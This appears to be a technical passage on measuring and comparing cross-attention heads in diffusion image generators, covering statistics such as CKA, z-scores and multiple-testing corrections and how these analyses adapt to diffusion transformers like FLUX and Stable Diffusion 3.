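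The length of a token's contribution vector doesn't indicate what the token contributes, and adding the lengths of several contributions doesn't generally give the length of their sum. Two vectors of length 5 have a combined length of 10 if they point the same way, but zero if they point in opposite directions. To study colour, one could measure how far each contribution extends along the direction that separates the outputs for "red" from those for "blue". These amounts can be positive or negative, and adding them across the tokens and heads in a layer gives their combined contribution along that direction.

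### Choosing a measure for the question

Removing the arbitrary coordinates does not determine which heads to call most important for colour, because a head can add a lot of information about colour and even more about everything else.

| Question | Suitable measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the head's output change with colour? | The unnormalised score ρ | Whether the head responds as strongly to other concepts |
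| Does the head respond more to colour than to other concepts? | Colour's share of the variance, or a z-score within the head | How much the head writes in total |
| Do two heads arrange the prompts in the same way? | Centred kernel alignment | The size of the outputs and their effect on the image |
| How much does the head change the image features? | The length of its output divided by the length of the features | What the change depicts |

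Bae and colleagues' score ρ measures how much a phrase changes what a head would write. It depends only on the head's OV matrix, so the choice of coordinates doesn't affect it. Suppose head A has a ρ of 10 for colour, and its scores for a range of concepts average 9 with a standard deviation of 2. Head B has a ρ of 2 for colour, and its scores for the same concepts average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Head A's output changes five times as much with colour, but its z-score is only 0.5, compared with 3 for head B. An investigator who wants to remove colour from pictures might start with head A, while one looking for a head specialised in colour would choose head B.

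Z-scores can exaggerate the importance of heads that hardly respond to anything. If head B's scores were all a thousand times smaller, its z-score would still be 3, so ρ is worth reporting alongside the z-score.

Concepts also differ in how much they change the text embedding. Adding "in Van Gogh style" may change it more than adding "red", which would raise ρ in most heads. Dividing ρ by the length of the change corrects for this. One can then compare the result with the head's effect on a random direction. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a random change of length 1 produces an output whose root-mean-square length is the square root of the sum of the head's squared singular values, divided by √768. A head whose only nonzero singular values are 3 and 1 has a baseline of 0.11. If a phrase that changes the embedding by a length of 1 has a ρ of 0.5 in this head, the head amplifies it about 4.4 times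 as much as a random direction. Other phrases of similar length make a stricter baseline, since real embeddings don't vary equally in all directions.

Comparisons between layers should also account for the size of the features that each layer changes. Bae and colleagues describe these features as a residual stream, a running total to which each cross-attention layer adds its output. An output of length 2 is a 20% change if the features have length 10, but only 2% if they have length 100. One can average this ratio over all positions and steps. A large ratio doesn't prove that a head matters, because later layers may not use the direction in which it changed the features. Ablation is still needed to test whether the head matters.

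### Comparing the geometry of two heads

Two heads may arrange the same prompts in similar ways even though their vectors have different widths. Kornblith and colleagues propose centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparisons of this kind. For n prompts, put one head's vectors in the rows of X and the other head's in the rows of Y, and subtract the average of each column. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

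where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula is equivalent to making a table of dot products between all pairs of prompts for each head and measuring how well the two tables match. A score of 1 means that the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall size.

CKA changes when one axis is stretched more than another. The original and stretched versions of the four-point example have a CKA of only 0.58, although they describe the same head. Applying CKA to the query-weighted keys instead gives exactly 1. For values, the right inputs are the vectors vW_O.

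Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that ignores every invertible change of coordinates, such as one based on canonical correlation analysis, gives all representations the same score when they have as many independent dimensions as there are examples. With 100 prompts, such a measure could fail to distinguish between any of Stable Diffusion 1.x's heads of width 160.

Ordinary CKA also gives high scores to unrelated data when the vectors are wide and the examples are few, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) show in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They quote an approximation for random data which, for two heads of the same width p and n examples, reduces to p / (p + n + 1). This gives the following chance levels for Stable Diffusion 1.x.

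| Head width | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

With 100 prompts, a CKA of 0.5 would be well above chance for two heads of width 40 but below chance for two of width 160. The layers on the coarse grids have the widest heads, so they would seem to contain the most similar heads even if all the keys were random. Real keys vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers these chance levels by an amount that will differ from head to head.

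Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA that leaves out each example's dot product with itself and adjusts the centring to match. When they compared image-recognition networks with recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA stayed high even after they replaced the recordings with random numbers or shuffled them so that they no longer matched the images. Debiased CKA fell to about zero in both cases. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models, found that adding noise or shuffling the examples raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no estimator of CKA can be completely unbiased, so even the debiased version has some bias. The paper also proposes a related distance whose square can be estimated without bias.

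All heads receive the same text embeddings, so even two heads that act like random matrices will preserve much of the embeddings' geometry and resemble each other. Debiasing does not correct for this. A better baseline than zero is the CKA between two random projections of the embeddings, with the same widths as the heads. Only similarity above this baseline suggests that the two heads have learned to emphasise the same distinctions.

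### Centring and shared directions

Vectors that all point in roughly the same direction have high cosine similarity whatever they encode. If the keys for "red car" and "blue car" are (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98. That number means little if keys for unrelated words have a similarity of 0.97. Comparing it with the average similarity of random pairs shows whether this is the case, and subtracting the average key from each key removes the shared direction.

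The baseline after centring is not zero either. With only two keys, centring makes them exact opposites, with a similarity of −1. For ten colours whose centred keys are equally long, the average similarity between different colours is −1/9, or about −0.11, so a pair at zero is slightly more alike than average.

Centring removes different information depending on which vectors are averaged. Subtracting the same vector from the keys of every token in a prompt has no effect on attention, because each query's logits all shift by the same amount and softmax is unchanged by such a shift. But the average key of "car" over ten colours is specific to "car" and helps determine where the word acts whatever its colour. Subtracting this average leaves only the differences due to colour.

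Centring the values by subtracting their mean u removes uW_O from the head's output at every position, because the attention weights at each position sum to one. This constant does not affect how the head distinguishes red from blue, but it may be a large part of the head's total effect. Centred values are therefore better for studying colour differences, and uncentred values for measuring how much a head contributes.

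### Unequal widths, head counts and grids

A vector with more entries tends to have a larger norm. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, heads on the coarse grids have keys with 160 entries, four times as many as on the finest grid, so entries of the same typical size double the norm. Dividing the norm by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, corrects this for raw keys. Logits are already divided by √d, so they need no further correction. The vectors vW_O have 320, 640 or 1,280 entries, depending on the layer. Before comparing layers, one should divide their norms by the square root of that number, unless the measure is already relative to the image features.

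In Stable Diffusion 2.x, the number of heads varies between layers. A head that supplies 10% of its layer's output therefore contributes half the average share in a layer of 5 heads, but twice the average in a layer of 20.

Image grids vary in size even more than widths do. The finest has 4,096 positions and the coarsest has 64, so summing attention over positions makes the finest grid seem 64 times as important. A head that gives "car" a weight of 0.1 at every position has a total of about 410 on the finest grid and 6.4 on the coarsest. Averaging over positions gives 0.1 for both.

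Measures of how concentrated a map is need a different correction. Entropy, a common one, is highest when a token's attention is spread evenly over the picture. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of positions, which is 8.3 on the finest grid and 4.2 on the coarsest. Dividing each map's entropy by its maximum puts all maps on a scale from 0 to 1, although a coarse map still can't show a small object as sharply as a fine one.

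DAAM enlarges all the maps to the same size, but the formula that Park and colleagues give for it then averages over heads, so the grids with the most heads have the most influence.

| Image grid | Share of heads in Stable Diffusion 1.x | Share of heads in Stable Diffusion 2.x |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 31% | 13% |
| 32 × 32 | 31% | 26% |
| 16 × 16 | 31% | 51% |
| 8 × 8 | 6% | 10% |

The same procedure therefore relies much more on coarse maps in version 2.x. A word's heat map could look more blurred there just because the head counts changed, even if each layer places the word as precisely as before. Averaging the heads within each layer before averaging the 16 layers gives each grid the same influence in both versions.

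### Testing 128 heads against many concepts

Even on a common scale, some scores will be high by chance. Comparing 128 heads with 34 concepts involves 4,352 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 218 of them would appear significant even if no head had any real preference. In Stable Diffusion XL, which has 1,300 heads, about 2,210 would.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0000115 for version 1.4. A shuffling test would need about 87,000 shuffles to reach such a small p-value. Recording the highest score from each shuffle, as described earlier for 128 heads, requires far fewer shuffles. The scores must first be put on a common scale. Otherwise, the highest score will nearly always come from the heads with the most variable scores, and real effects in other heads may be missed.

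For head relevance vectors, one could shuffle the 340 concept words among the 34 concepts, keeping ten words in each, and recompute the scores for all the heads. The same images can be used for every shuffle because the concept words don't affect generation. Shuffling also reveals heads that respond mainly to single words. If a head responds strongly to "white" but not to other colours, it will score highly on whichever shuffled group contains "white", so a high score on the real colour group is no longer surprising.

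Avoiding every false positive may be too strict when making a shortlist of heads for ablation. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected proportion of false positives among the selected results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05k/m, and selects the first k results. If 100 of the 4,352 pairs qualify, the threshold is about 0.0011, and on average no more than about five of the 100 should be false. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. All the heads share the same prompts and pictures, so it is sensible to test the shortlist on new words and pictures.

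The number of independent observations is also easy to overestimate, because each head's 105,000 counts come from only 2,100 pictures. For a head with no preference, the standard error of colour's share would be 0.05 percentage points if all the counts were independent, and 0.37 points if every step in a picture had the same winner. The true error is probably between these, because the picture changes gradually but the procedure draws new concept words at each step. Resampling whole pictures instead of individual counts gives a more realistic estimate of the error.

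## Applying the analysis to diffusion transformers

Many newer open image generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar blocks that all work on the same image grid. Layers are easier to compare because grid size no longer varies with depth. How the text enters the network determines whether an investigator can still compute keys and values from the prompt alone.

PixArt-style models keep separate cross-attention layers. Before the first of these, a small learned network φ, the projection, transforms each text embedding c. Every head then computes its keys and values from the result:

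K = φ(c)W_K,  V = φ(c)W_V

The projection φ receives neither the image nor the step number, so each prompt still has fixed keys and values. But because φ is non-linear, a linear probe may be able to read a property from φ(c) that no linear probe could read from the text encoder's output c. The rule that a head cannot create a linear distinction therefore holds only relative to φ(c).

### A relation head and a shape head

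Wang and colleagues trained small PixArt-style models from scratch, which let them control what the models learned. Their 10,000 training images each show two different shapes, one red and one blue, with captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". The captions cover eight spatial relations and often leave out a colour word.

Some models received random text embeddings, in which every token has a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the caption, so the vector for "circle" contains nothing about the other words. Other models received T5 embeddings. The largest models, with 12 layers of 12 heads, learned the task about equally well, placing the shapes correctly in 84% of images with random embeddings and 81% with T5. Without the position code, accuracy with random embeddings was only 21%, because the model couldn't distinguish "red square above blue circle" from "blue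 circle above red square".

With random embeddings, two heads did much to determine where each object went. In L2H8 (layer 2, head 8), the key of "above" best matches queries from the top of the picture, and the match weakens smoothly towards the bottom. The head is active from the first denoising step, when the image is still pure noise, so its queries must depend mainly on position. Its output marks the area where the first object belongs. L4H3, which links each shape word to its object, becomes active later.

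To test whether L4H3 uses this mark, Wang and colleagues added L2H8's output to the position codes of the image grid and gave the sum to L4H3 as its image features. The marked positions then attended to "square", but the pattern was weak without the mark. The value of "above" in L2H8 thus helps determine where "square" acts in L4H3.

Removing L2H8's attention to the relation words cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33% in the images generated for this test. Removing L4H3's attention to the shape words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Doing the same to other heads had little effect in either test. Shape accuracy stayed fairly high without L4H3, so other heads can probably supply much of the same information.

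### Relation and colour in a T5 object word

Because T5's encoder attends in both directions, even "a" can have 100 different vectors across the 100 crossed prompts, whereas in CLIP it has only one. Any token's keys and values may therefore contain information about the car's colour.

In Wang and colleagues' T5 models, this mixing changed which words affected the image. Hiding the relation word from the image had little effect, but hiding the second shape word lowered shape, binding and relation accuracy by 50%, and hiding the first lowered relation accuracy by 15%. The image model evidently got the relation from the shape words.

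Variance partitioning shows what the second shape word's vector contains. The table gives the share of variance that only the named factor explains, before and after the projection.

| Factor | T5 embedding | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Second shape | 37.5% | 14.9% |
| Second object's colour | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| First shape | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| Relation | 12.1% | 21.3% |
| All four together | 73.2% | 53.4% |

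The projection raised the shares of colour and relation by at least 70% before any head had processed the word. Suppose a head's keys had a colour share of 8%, the same as the projected embeddings it receives. Compared with T5's output, the head would seem to amplify colour, even though it left the share unchanged. The baseline for a head in these models should therefore be the projected embedding. The colour factor had only two levels, so the result may not hold for ten colours.

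Wang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the relation information. For "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they changed only the embedding of "square":

new embedding = old embedding − v(lower left) + 3 v(lower right)

Each v is the average shift that comes with a relation. When the vector was added, the objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours. Tripling the vector makes the change larger than a normal caption would, so the test doesn't measure how strongly the model usually relies on this direction. Adding the vector also changes the key and value of "square" in every head at once.

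To find the heads that use the relation for placement, they multiplied each head's query weights by the position codes and its key weights by the relation vectors, which requires no images. In head L3H7, the resulting maps were almost perfect gradients, with an average cosine similarity of −0.98 to the direction the relation names. A negative value is expected for the second shape word, because in "circle above square" the square belongs below.

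Adding one word to the prompt disrupted this arrangement. The training captions never put "the" before a shape. When Wang and colleagues added it before the second object, relation accuracy in the T5 model fell from 81% to 50%, while the share of images with the right colour on each shape rose from 82% to 89%. Across all relations, the first object was now on average 34 pixels to the left of the second in a 128-pixel image, compared with less than one pixel before. The extra word shifted the second shape's embedding along the relation directions, and L3H7's cosine similarity changed from −0.98 to 0.45. The model with random embeddings was unaffected.

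Wang and colleagues attribute the fragility to the model reading both the relation and the object from a single word. However, a smaller model that they trained with CLIP embeddings also depended mainly on the second shape word, and its relation accuracy was still about 82% after "the" was added. Storing the relation in an object word therefore does not by itself make a model fragile. Colour studies have a further reason to use several templates, because a small change in wording can move a T5 object word's embedding along the directions under study.

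The method transferred only partly to PixArt-Sigma, a pre-trained model. Only eight of 30 object pairs gave relation accuracy worth analysing. For the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human", masking tokens showed that the relation word mattered most, with some information in the nouns, unlike in the small T5 model. Weight screening identified three candidate heads, but Wang and colleagues report no ablation of them.

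Larger models may also spread information more widely. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) looked for the blocks that matter most for different kinds of knowledge, such as places and artistic styles. This knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks in SANA, which also uses cross-attention, but was more scattered in PixArt-α.

Individual heads can still behave consistently. In *Attention of a Kiss*, Cole and Grierson (2025) recorded the cross-attention maps of Wan2.1, a video generator with 30 blocks of 12 heads. For the word "cat", one head in block 15 followed the cat's outline through all 25 denoising steps, while another attended across the whole scene. This was one exploratory example, but their recordings keep heads, blocks and steps separate, which a head-by-head analysis requires.

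### When text and image share one attention operation

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 have no separate cross-attention layers. Image and text tokens each produce queries, keys and values, and every head joins them into one sequence:

Q = [Q_image; Q_text],  K = [K_image; K_text],  V = [V_image; V_text]

The head then applies attention as usual. Image positions draw information from words and from one another, and words draw information from the image. This joint attention updates both the image and text vectors, so the next layer computes its text keys and values from vectors that already depend on the image. A word's keys and values therefore vary across layers, denoising steps and random seeds.

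Text keys can change between denoising steps even in the first layer, before the text tokens have received any information from the image. This is because each layer adjusts its text and image inputs according to the denoising step and a single CLIP vector for the whole prompt, as *ConceptAttention* (2025) describes.

An investigator therefore has to record keys and values while the model generates an image. FLUX.1-dev has 1,368 heads. Recording one token from the 100 crossed prompts over 30 steps gives about 4.1 million keys per seed, compared with 12,800 in Stable Diffusion 1.x.

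Several seeds are necessary because the image adds variation that has nothing to do with the prompt. For colour i, object j and seed s, the earlier formula gains a term:

x_ijs = m + a_i + b_j + g_ij + e_ijs

In a U-Net, e is always zero. Suppose that in a joint-attention head the colour shifts have a variance of 1, e has a variance of 9, and everything else is constant. With one seed per prompt, colour would explain about 10% of the variance. Averaging each prompt over nine independent seeds would reduce the variance of e to 1 and raise colour's share to about 50%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes single-seed results and the second describes nine-seed averages, so any variance share should be reported with the number of seeds.

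The rows that contain the text keys depend on the model. According to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), the medium version of Stable Diffusion 3 puts 4,096 image tokens before 333 text tokens in a single sequence, while FLUX.1 puts the text first. Taking the first 333 keys in Stable Diffusion 3 would therefore give image keys instead of text keys. Of the 333 text tokens, 77 come from CLIP and 256 from T5, so a word like "car" appears twice, once from each encoder, and the two copies need separate data sets.

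FLUX.1 takes its text tokens only from T5, but *SHIFT* (2026) explains that the CLIP vector for the whole prompt also influences the model's blocks. As in Stable Diffusion XL, anyone swapping prompts must account for this second text route.

Attention maps also change meaning, because each image position now divides its attention among words and other image positions. A word's weight can therefore fall just because the image keys match better. Dividing the word's weight by the total weight on text gives its share of the attention on text, but the total is worth reporting too.

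### What the word keys of FLUX contain

Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) come closest to a head-by-head study of word keys in a current model in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*. They gave FLUX.1-dev prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and recorded the keys of the object words during generation. For each head, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the object appeared in the finished picture.

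The probes did little better than chance in the early layers but were up to 91.0% accurate in the middle ones, and the best 300 heads all exceeded 80%. No probe could do this for repeated runs of one prompt in a U-Net, because the keys are the same in every run. Word identity could explain some of the accuracy if FLUX omits certain objects more often than others, but the early keys should identify the words at least as well, and probes on those keys were close to chance. The middle layers' keys must therefore contain information about the picture.

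Baek and colleagues then changed the keys. In each of the best 300 heads, they found the direction from the average key of objects that appeared to the average key of objects that were missing. They moved the key of every requested object in that direction for the first 15 of 30 steps. The table shows the share of images that contained all the requested objects.

| Change to the keys | Two objects | Four objects | Six objects |
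|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| "Missing" direction, best 300 heads | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Opposite direction, best 300 heads | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Random direction, best 300 heads | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| "Missing" direction, 300 random heads | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| "Missing" direction, all heads | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Making a key look more like that of a missing object caused FLUX to draw the object more often. Shifting the key in the opposite direction made FLUX draw it less often, which is good evidence that the direction matters. With six objects, though, a random direction in the same heads produced more than half of the gain, so much of the gain comes from the choice of heads. In 100 failed images, changing the missing object's own key restored the object 70% of the time, while changing the keys of objects that were present restored it only 14% of the time.

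When Baek and colleagues changed the keys of attribute words as well as object words, the score for correct shapes rose from 0.50 to 0.58, but the score for correct colours rose only from 0.79 to 0.80. They had trained the probes on missing objects, so a direction learned from wrong colours might work better for colour.

Text vectors in deeper layers also lose information about the words. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) reports that probes for broad word types, such as nouns, adjectives and numerals, became less accurate with depth in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. Accuracy fell fastest for spatial words. The paper suggests this happens because training penalises errors only in the image, so nothing directly forces the text vectors to preserve the prompt. Adding text vectors from early layers back into later ones raised the overall score on a prompt-following test by 6.48%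 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 5.64% in FLUX.

*DifFRACT* (2026) similarly found that most features in a late text layer of a joint-attention model carried no word content and responded to control tokens such as the end marker. A key that encodes "red" in an early layer may therefore encode little about the word in a later one. Probes for word type can't confirm this for individual colours, because "red" and "blue" are both adjectives.

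### PCA of the image side in Stable Diffusion 3

*Seg4Diff* (2025) applied PCA to the queries, keys and values of image tokens in every layer of Stable Diffusion 3. In most layers, the main components reflected position in the image. In layer 9, they separated meaningful regions, such as different objects. Because the analysis covered image tokens and not words, the results show how the model groups parts of a picture, but not whether the model groups "red car" with "red cup".

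Layer 9 also stood out in its value norms. Averaged over images from 50 prompts, its text-token values had much larger norms than its image-token values, and excluding padding widened the gap. In layers 7 and 8, certain heads had unusually large norms for image values instead. These norms don't account for the output matrix, so multiplying the values by it before measuring them would make the comparison more reliable.

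Blurring each image position's attention across neighbouring text tokens in layer 9 produced pictures unrelated to the prompt, while the same change in other layers mostly caused minor damage, which supports the importance of layer 9. Different heads in this layer attended to different parts of an object, such as a bear's ears or legs. Layer 9 also stood out in Stable Diffusion 3.5, while layers 12 and 17 stood out in FLUX.1-dev.

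*Seg4Diff* switched off the T5 encoder in its main analysis to save memory and used only the CLIP tokens. It therefore measured the value norms for text on a reduced version of Stable Diffusion 3, and the full model might distribute text information differently.

### Testing heads in newer models

Single heads can also have visible effects. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) perturbed one head at a time in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev and used the result to steer generation. Some heads affected lighting, structure or colour, and some did so consistently, for example by adding a glow.

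A colour change in such a test need not come from the prompt. A joint-attention head's output at image position i has two parts:

Σ_text A_ij v_j W_O + Σ_image A_ij v_j W_O

The second part moves information between image positions, including colours already in the image. Disturbing the whole head changes both parts, but removing only the first would test whether the head brings colour from the text.

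The most recent models add another complication by using a language model as the text encoder. They wrap the prompt in a chat template, whose fixed tokens mark, for instance, the end of the user's message. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when prompts are short, these tokens receive most of the attention from image positions to text. In Qwen-Image, five template tokens received 19% of all attention from image positions, and about eight prompt tokens received 4.6%. In FLUX.2, 33 template tokens received 22%, and the prompt received 1.6%.

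At the encoder's output, the template tokens contained little about the prompt. Replacing them with an average over 100 other prompts usually left the picture almost unchanged. Inside the image model, though, they acquired information about the object. In a test with "An apple", preventing them from attending to the prompt left the apple intact, but preventing them from attending to the image in the first two blocks destroyed it, so they must have got the information about the apple from the image.

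Li and colleagues also copied queries, keys and values from a run with "A banana" into the run with "An apple", one head at a time. The apple became a banana after they had copied about 18% of the 1,440 heads, starting with those that attended least to the prompt words, but no banana appeared when they started with those that attended most. How much a head attends to a word therefore poorly predicts whether it helps determine the object.

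These swaps included the queries, keys and values of the image tokens. When Li and colleagues swapped only text tokens, whether from the prompt or the template, the banana never appeared. So the head-by-head result doesn't show that the words' keys or values in the chosen heads carried the object. Testing that would require swapping only the words' keys or only their values.

Li and colleagues describe the heads that attend most to the prompt as largely inert. Removing the top 288 lowered accuracy on a prompt-following test only from 76.1% to 75.5%, while removing 288 random heads lowered it to 51.3%. But they removed the heads only during the last 80% of the steps, because the early steps are more sensitive. The same heads could still matter at the start, when the model determines which object to draw. *TexTailor* (2026) shows that text matters most in the early blocks of several joint-attention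 models, where replacing the text vectors with zeros did the most damage (blocks 0 to 20).

### Which steps carry over

Crossing colours with objects, testing probes on new objects, and shuffling labels to find chance levels all work unchanged in all these models. The other steps need the following changes.

| Step | PixArt-style cross-attention | Joint attention |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens | Consider every word, since T5 mixes them | Also separate CLIP from T5 copies, and record template tokens where the model has them |
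| Recording keys and values | Apply the projection first | Record them during generation, with the layer, step and seed |
| Baseline for a head | The projected text embedding | The text vectors that enter that layer at that step |
| Weighting keys by queries | No change | Use queries from image positions, recorded at the same step as the keys |
| Swapping keys or values | No change | Swap the word's vectors only, at matching layers and steps |
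| Ablating a head | No change | Remove only the text part of its output |

In a joint-attention model, even a clean swap affects more of the computation than in a U-Net. Replacing the value of "car" in one layer changes the image, and the changed image alters the keys and values of every word in later layers. To measure the direct effect of one layer's value, an investigator can keep the later text vectors as they were recorded in the run without the swap and let only the image change.
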